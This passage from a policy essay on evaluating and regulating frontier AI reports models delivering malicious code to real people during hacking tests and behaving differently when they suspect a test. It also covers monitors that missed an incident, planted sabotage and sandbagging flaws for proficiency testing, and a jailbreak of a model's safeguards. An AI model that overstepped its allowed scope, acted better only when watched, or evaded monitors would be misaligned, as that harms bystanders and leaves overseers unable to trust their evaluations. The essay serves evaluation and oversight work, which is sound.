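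Anthropic had reached a similar view after studying three other incidents, in which its models broke into real systems while it was running hacking tests built by an outside partner. In July it reported that the models seemed to have believed they were in a simulation. By September it had replayed the transcripts, decided that the reasoning was biased, and acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs from what the model wrote. Its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe.

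### One hundred scenarios

To find out whether the July attack was an isolated incident, UK AISI also generated 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a permitted target and a history of failed attempts, and ran eight models through them. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main explanation in its reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
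|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The zero for Opus 5.5 is more reassuring than the zero for GPT-5.5. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because an attack would be wrong, while GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's reasoning might go ahead. GPT-5.5 also often continued the attack in replays that began with it already under way, though these results count preparations as well as attempts. Its zero therefore shouldn't be generalised beyond these 100 exercises. The 8 per cent for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because in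 153 of its 200 runs it ran out of room for text before the exercise ended.

### Models that suspect a test

A model may suspect that its surroundings are simulated, that someone is testing its alignment, or both. The two suspicions can distort results in opposite directions. A model that thinks no real person will get hurt may behave worse than it would in real use. If it thinks someone is grading its conduct, it may behave better, just as Volkswagen's diesel cars polluted less during emissions tests. These suspicions can also be wrong, as when Mythos 5 treated the real world as a test.

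In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs. Later Anthropic models raised it much more often and attacked less. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Anthropic has some evidence for training, since adding more alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude only that they can't confidently attribute the improvement to alignment. Both explanations could be partly right, but this cautious conclusion is better for now, particularly as Anthropic benefits from the training explanation.

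The problem has since become worse. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. The model did not necessarily believe this or act on it. But if a laboratory ran such a model 300 times and saw no misbehaviour, there would be only about 12 runs in which the model had not considered that it might be in a test. A model that misbehaved in one in five such runs would still have a 7 per cent chance of showing no misbehaviour in all 12 (0.8¹²). A large test may therefore provide very little evidence about how the model acts when it does not suspect a test.

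Some of the suspicion never appears in the written reasoning, so Anthropic's researchers also look at the model's internal activity, as cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 32 per cent for Opus 5, an automated judge found internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this shaped a choice it made. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because awareness matters much less if the model behaves the same anyway.

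When a model recognises that a scenario is simulated, its results can be almost impossible to interpret. In 89 per cent of its runs in the 100 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that the replies to its actions were fabricated. UK AISI therefore left it out of the main replay analysis. Its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that nothing is real. This is sound advice, because Mythos 5 wrote the same thing while attacking a real person.

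AI models can sometimes tell who is testing them. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that, despite precautions, an AI agent inside one of its sealed test environments had worked out the institute's name, the identity of a person operating it and a timeline of some of its research. A public laboratory that keeps using the same machines and style of exercise is likely to become easier to recognise.

### When the evaluator's test reaches real people

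In the July test, UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools, so Mythos 5 did not break out of a sealed environment. The institute had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, because such instructions had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training. In some runs, a mistake in the task description also led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise within the rules. UK AISI's general security monitoring picked up the traffic, but the institute had no system for watching the test as it ran.

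The last safeguards were therefore a maintainer who rejected the code and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious and opened it in an isolated environment. An evaluator should not depend on outsiders to contain its experiments. In Anthropic's incidents, the internet connection was accidental, and the models' instructions stated that they had no access. Evaluators therefore have to guard against both risky design choices and configuration mistakes.

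UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. It tightened its controls on internet access, added live monitoring and reviewed the design of its exercises, and by 1 October it could resume most of the work (UK AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). No formal standard exists yet for others to follow, but UK AISI offers to help establish practices that could later inform one (*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026).

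Containment makes tests less realistic, because a sealed network lacks much of what an agent would meet in real use and a simulated internet may look fake to a capable model. For dangerous exercises, it is still worthwhile. An evaluator can allow connections only to a short list of necessary sites, have someone outside the project check the connection before the first run, and let a live monitor stop the test. The monitor should check actions as well as written reasoning, since Anthropic found that its new monitors based on reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident it studied, while its live blocking monitors reliably caught such behaviour. The national laboratories have long experience of reviewing hazardous experiments before they start, which may be one of the most useful things they could bring to AI testing.

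An evaluator also shouldn't be the only judge of its own accident. UK AISI had an interest in blaming the model, just as Anthropic had an interest in blaming the test. UK AISI was frank about its mistakes, the two organisations published separate analyses, and UK AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review. This response is much better than the Navy's first investigation of the Iowa explosion.

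### Putting together an assessment

Any one kind of test can mislead, so a credible assessment has to combine several that fail for different reasons. Varied scenarios are the easiest to produce. They show which conditions trigger a behaviour; for example, the explicit ban stopped most of Mythos 5's attacks, while the 16 additions stopped none. But a model that behaves well in every scenario tested may still misbehave in one that nobody thought to include. Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, which is roughly what its models encountered.

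Records of real use show what a model did when it had real work to do, and test awareness seems to be much less of a problem there. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that simulation awareness appeared in 0.76 per cent of its internal traffic. But a search that finds no incidents may have missed them. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, then discovered that it had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. It widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which a first scan flagged 9.2 million for closer review, and found nothing else as serious. A new model also has few such records before its release, and none from situations that have yet to arise.

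Studying a model's internals can reveal a difference between what it writes and what it is processing. In the Mythos 5 incident that Anthropic studied, this evidence weakly suggested that the model's statements about being in a simulation were sometimes more confident than its internal state. Such evidence is limited because researchers can recognise only some of the patterns in a model's activity. If they find no sign of deception, the model may be honest or their tools may have missed the relevant pattern.

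Training history can explain where a tendency came from and whether it is likely to return. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on its Mythos Preview model, covers checks on the training exercises, monitoring of the training data and the risk that training had contaminated the company's own measures of alignment. Checking for contamination is essential, because a model trained on something close to the test may pass without being safer elsewhere. But even a full search may not explain a tendency. Anthropic looked through its training data for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single cause. It found examples of such reasoning during training, but they didn't become more common as training went on.

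If each of these four methods missed a third of serious problems, and they failed independently, all four would miss only about 1 per cent (1/3⁴). In practice, their failures overlap. For example, if researchers study a model's internals only during staged scenarios, a model that behaves differently under test could distort the evidence from both methods. Evaluators should therefore also examine a model's internals as it processes records of real work, and build some scenarios from those records, as UK AISI did when it replayed the July transcript. They also need to know that their methods can find a problem, which an outside team can check by planting one.

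A public laboratory can write test scenarios by itself, but most other parts of misalignment testing require the developer's records, and often the model's weights. With only the scenarios, the laboratory can report how the model behaved in them and how often it showed signs of treating a scenario as a test, but it would have no good basis for calling the model aligned.

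## Reporting results, checking them and deciding what follows

A laboratory's report that it found no serious flaw in a model means little unless readers know how often the laboratory detects such flaws when they exist. Measurement laboratories routinely check this with proficiency tests. An organiser sends every laboratory a portion of the same material, such as water with a known amount of lead, and each laboratory measures it without knowing the right answer.

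A common way to score the results is

E = (x − X)/√(U² + V²)

where x is the laboratory's result, X is the organiser's reference value, and U and V are the uncertainties they each state. The laboratory passes if E lies between −1 and 1. If the reference value is 10.0 micrograms of lead, give or take 0.3, and a laboratory reports 10.6, give or take 0.4, then E is 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and the laboratory fails. With a stated uncertainty of 0.8, it would have passed with a score of 0.7. The score therefore penalises overconfidence as well as error.

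Laboratory staff can also recognise a test, and may then take more care than usual. American rules require medical laboratories to handle test samples the same way as patients' samples, and forbid them to compare results with another laboratory before the deadline. Houston's crime laboratory goes further and secretly mixes mock evidence into its analysts' ordinary casework.

### Models with planted flaws

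In the AI version, an outside team trains a flaw into some copies of a model. One copy might sabotage code whenever a particular company's name appears, and another might perform below its ability on chemistry questions. The team gives the laboratory a mixture of flawed and sound copies without revealing which are which. The sound copies need some harmless extra training, or the laboratory could pick out the flawed ones by looking for signs of tampering. To succeed, the laboratory should have to identify the flaw, not just report that something seems wrong.

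Anthropic ran a small exercise of this kind in 2025. Its researchers trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that score AI answers, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded. The team that failed was the only one without the model's weights and training data. Four attempts to find one flaw can't establish a detection rate, but the result supports the case for giving evaluators deeper access.

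Suppose Congress wants evidence that a laboratory catches at least 90 per cent of planted flaws. If the true rate were exactly 90 per cent, the chance of catching n flaws in a row would be 0.9ⁿ. That is 5.2 per cent for 28 flaws and 4.7 per cent for 29, so catching 29 in a row shows a rate of at least 90 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. A laboratory that missed one flaw would need to catch 45 out of 46.

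This standard is demanding, because a laboratory that really catches 95 per cent of flaws would get all 29 right only about 23 per cent of the time (0.95²⁹). Showing a rate of at least 80 per cent takes 14 successes in a row, which may be a more realistic goal for misalignment.

The sound copies matter just as much, since a laboratory that called every model flawed would catch all 29 flawed copies. If it also cleared 29 sound copies, it would show that it wrongly calls at most 10 per cent of sound copies flawed. At 30 days each, the 58 tests would use as much staff time as testing every model in the earlier illustrative caseload for more than a year and a half. The laboratory would have to spread them over several years or use shorter tests, but shorter tests would reveal less about how well it carries out full ones.

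The detection rate would also apply only to flaws like the planted ones. A flaw that somebody adds deliberately in a week may be easier to find than one that develops over months of training, so the outside team should keep inventing new kinds of flaws to plant.

NIST accredits other laboratories and requires them to take proficiency tests, but it can't credibly set the test for its own AI testing center. UK AISI or METR could set it instead. They wouldn't need a developer's permission to plant flaws in a model for the test, because Moonshot has published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro and anyone with enough computing power can modify them.

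Evaluation reports should give the laboratory's detection rate next to its verdict. Suppose one model in ten has a serious flaw. If a laboratory that catches 80 per cent of flaws and raises no false alarms clears a model, the chance that the model is flawed falls from 10 per cent to about 2.2 per cent (0.02/0.92). If the laboratory catches only 30 per cent, the chance falls to about 7.2 per cent, although the two reports might read the same if they left out the detection rate.

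### What a second laboratory adds

A second laboratory can catch some of the flaws the first one misses, as Livermore can when it reviews Los Alamos's warheads. If each laboratory catches 80 per cent of flaws and their misses are independent, 4 per cent of flaws (0.2 × 0.2) will get past both, so together they will catch 96 per cent.

Laboratories that use similar methods tend to miss the same flaws. If r is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss a flaw is

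0.2² + r × 0.2 × 0.8

If the laboratories' misses have a correlation of 0.5, 12 per cent of flaws escape both laboratories, so together they catch only 88 per cent. When the first laboratory misses a flaw, the second has a 60 per cent chance of missing it too.

If one laboratory catches 80 per cent of flaws, adding a second that catches only 60 per cent would raise the total to 92 per cent (1 − 0.2 × 0.4), provided their misses were independent. A weaker second laboratory with different methods can therefore add more than one that is as good as the first but uses similar methods. The second laboratory should at least write its own scenarios and use a different model to grade transcripts. An organiser could measure the overlap by giving both laboratories the same planted flaws. If each missed 20 out of 100, and both missed the same 12, the correlation between their misses would be 0.5.

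Two laboratories also raise more false alarms than one. If each wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound models, and their errors are independent, together they will wrongly flag nearly 10 per cent. Somebody therefore has to settle disagreements. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, sets out a procedure for this. At first, only government examiners would examine developers. Once there were enough good private verifiers, one would also examine each developer in each area of risk. If the two sets of findings differed markedly, the regulator would review them and could order another examination. The proposal would be stronger if it also required the two examiners to use different methods.

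### Advice, triggers and bars

A test result can be advice, which the developer is free to ignore. It can also trigger safeguards agreed on beforehand, such as a stricter filter or a release to only a few customers, or it can block the release entirely.

Under much of what Washington has adopted or considered, test results are only advisory. S. 2938, the U.S. Senate bill on AI evaluation, would bar releases by developers that refuse to take part, but not releases of models that test badly. Executive Order 14409 rules out using its testing scheme as a licensing system. OpenAI proposed a stronger version in June 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) explains that the proposal would make testing by CAISI compulsory before release, but CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. CAISI would miss many deadlines if it had too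 few staff.

Advice can work well when the developer wants to fix the problem, as Anthropic did when it built its nuclear classifier with NNSA, but it works badly when the fix would delay an important release.

The ARI proposal relies more on triggers. Each developer would publish a plan that lists the test results that would require it to act, and the government would set minimum standards for these plans. If the developer and the government disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would have to stop further development or deployment until they resolved the disagreement. Triggers are attractive mainly because people argue about what should follow from a result before they know which company it will hurt.

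In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that a model that fails its review should stay off the market. Sexton points out that neither of the two House proposals for private verifiers requires anyone to decide, before release, whether to block a model. Under one of them, the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could then suspend the model.

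A test used to block releases needs to be much more accurate than one used only to advise developers. Suppose developers release 35 models a year, of which three are dangerous enough to stop, and the test catches 80 per cent of those but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. Each year it will flag, on average, 2.4 dangerous models and 3.2 acceptable ones, so more than half of its flags will be wrong. If the flags are only advice, the wrong ones lead to some meetings and extra checks for developers, but if they block releases, they keep about three acceptable models a year off the market.

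If two such laboratories made independent errors, barring a model only when both found it dangerous would stop only about one sound model every three years, but would let through 36 per cent of the dangerous ones. It would therefore make sense to require safeguards when either laboratory finds a model dangerous, and to bar the model only when both do.

### The Fable 5 directive

The government has already taken models off the market without any of these rules. Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Three days later, it received an export control directive to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed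 that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company later traced the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried, including its older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code.

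A senior administration official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic's account is more detailed, but the company has the most to lose, and the public can't check either account against the original report.

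The US Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. According to a Reuters report carried by the German broadcaster DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed in a letter the commitments Anthropic had made in return. By then the company had trained a new filter, which blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests than before.

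According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's testers thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness prompted the directive. Sexton writes that the officials who received the warning had not been involved in the earlier safety evaluations.

The executive order from ten days earlier did not prevent this. According to Lawfare, its disclaimer about licensing came from a fear that voluntary review would become a licensing system. But the disclaimer limits only what officials can do under that section of the order, and Commerce used export law.

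### Other models the government held back

The government treated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 similarly, but less severely. The company limited its launch on 26 June to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration approved a wider release in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that after the Fable directive no developer could treat such a request as voluntary. The think tank is a firm critic of the administration, but OpenAI itself announced the government's request.

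There is much less evidence that other models have been rejected in private. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, Axios, 6 December 2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. It also says the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models", but doesn't name them or attribute the rejections to the NSA in particular. In August, ARI had also written that the administration was regularly preventing releases, again without naming any.

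The NSA clearly wants a large role. In August, its deputy director said the agency wanted access to all models but did not say which companies were taking part, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The Fable and GPT-5.6 decisions are well documented, but no stronger source confirms that the NSA itself has rejected a model.

VandeHei considers the agency's involvement smart and proactive. The same article reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google privately told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption, and that the administration asked them to pause that work. Speed and secrecy may sometimes be necessary, and publishing the details in this case could have helped attackers. But a developer whose model the government rejects in secret has no published standard to meet and no clear way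 to appeal. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which his family had invested. The example is hypothetical, but secrecy would make a real case hard to detect.

Some of this secrecy is easy to avoid. Tech Policy Press's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the detailed benchmarks classified but publishing the screening test that determines which models need review.

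### Should the tester also decide?

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents in the United States. It determines the probable cause and recommends changes, but it can't order an airline to make them. That power belongs to regulators such as the Federal Aviation Administration. Congress made the board fully independent of the Transportation Department in the 1970s, partly because an investigator may have to conclude that a regulator's own mistakes contributed to a crash.

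The same separation would help an AI laboratory report honestly. If a finding of deception automatically took a model away from hundreds of millions of users, the testers would have a strong reason to keep looking for an innocent explanation. The decision to allow a model also depends on things the laboratory doesn't measure, such as how much hospitals or network defenders would lose without it. A separate laboratory can also report that an official approved a model against the evidence. An official who also ran the tests would be unlikely to admit this.

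The main objection is that people in power ignore findings they don't have to act on. After two commuter trains collided in Connecticut in 1969, the safety board began recommending systems that automatically stop trains before they crash. Congress didn't require them until 2008, after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people, and the railways didn't finish installing them until 2020. The Fable case also supports the objection, since CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on the directive.

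Giving the laboratory the final decision would solve this problem but bring back the pressure on its findings. It would be better to require the official to respond promptly. The transportation secretary must reply in writing to each of the safety board's recommendations within 90 days. A developer could release two more models in that time, so an AI law should allow a few days at most. Agreed safeguards should take effect while the official decides.

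Emergency orders need a check as well. Under the ARI proposal, only senior officials in offices named by law could issue one. It would take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. To grant the extension, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. If this rule had covered the Fable directive, the government would have had to go to court by 15 June or let Anthropic switch the models back on. The FRONTIER Act also separates testing from deciding, but Sexton objects that leaving the decision to the commerce secretary causes delay and exposes the decision to politics.

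### Who would control the rules

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to have more power over developers, including his own company. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, and evaluators inside the companies. The law would also set speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own development, and pace progress at the frontier more generally. Amodei opposes a complete pause. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarises an Axios report, he suggested letting the government block training or releases, and having developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next.

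In June, Amodei had proposed modelling AI regulation on agencies like the FAA. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also called for limits on overly broad regulatory power. The company took the same position on the day it lost Fable 5. It wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair and transparent legal process based on technical facts.

ARI trusts developers less. Under its proposal, they could advise on the standards but not write them, and only the government could impose penalties. Developers would pay private verifiers through a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could get more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. Verifiers and government examiners would rotate, and the law would restrict moves between their jobs and jobs at the companies they examine. The system would end after nine years unless Congress renewed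 it.

Critics on the right fear that large developers will use such rules to keep out competitors. White House adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI. He had earlier argued that developers should ensure the safety of their own products (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Legal scholar Kristian Stout warns that even the executive order's voluntary review could become a barrier that favours established companies (International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*).

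Critics on the left also distrust the developers but want more regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself and points out that the company calling for a slower race is currently leading it. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) argues that regulation is necessary but that Anthropic and OpenAI shouldn't design it.

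Khan gives the most specific account of how capture could happen. Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would develop its test methods with the companies it tests, and an agency that keeps revising its standards is always open to influence from whoever knows the most. Required audits and evaluations could also deter a start-up just as its models reached the frontier.

These are good reasons to pay the evaluator from public funds, keep developers from writing its tests, and apply the rules only to the largest companies, but much weaker reasons to have no rules. The Fable directive shows that officials can block a model even without an AI law, and that a company may then get little explanation and no hearing.

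Capture by the White House is just as serious a risk, and the ARI proposal guards against it mainly through the courts. The proposal allows a single agency to set the standards, run the tests and impose the penalties, so an administration that controlled that agency could influence all three. Having a separate laboratory run the tests would make that harder.

Proficiency tests could help detect either kind of capture. An outside team could plant the same flaws in models from several developers and compare how many the laboratory finds in each. If the laboratory found most of the flaws in one company's models but few in another's, Congress would have good reason to ask why.
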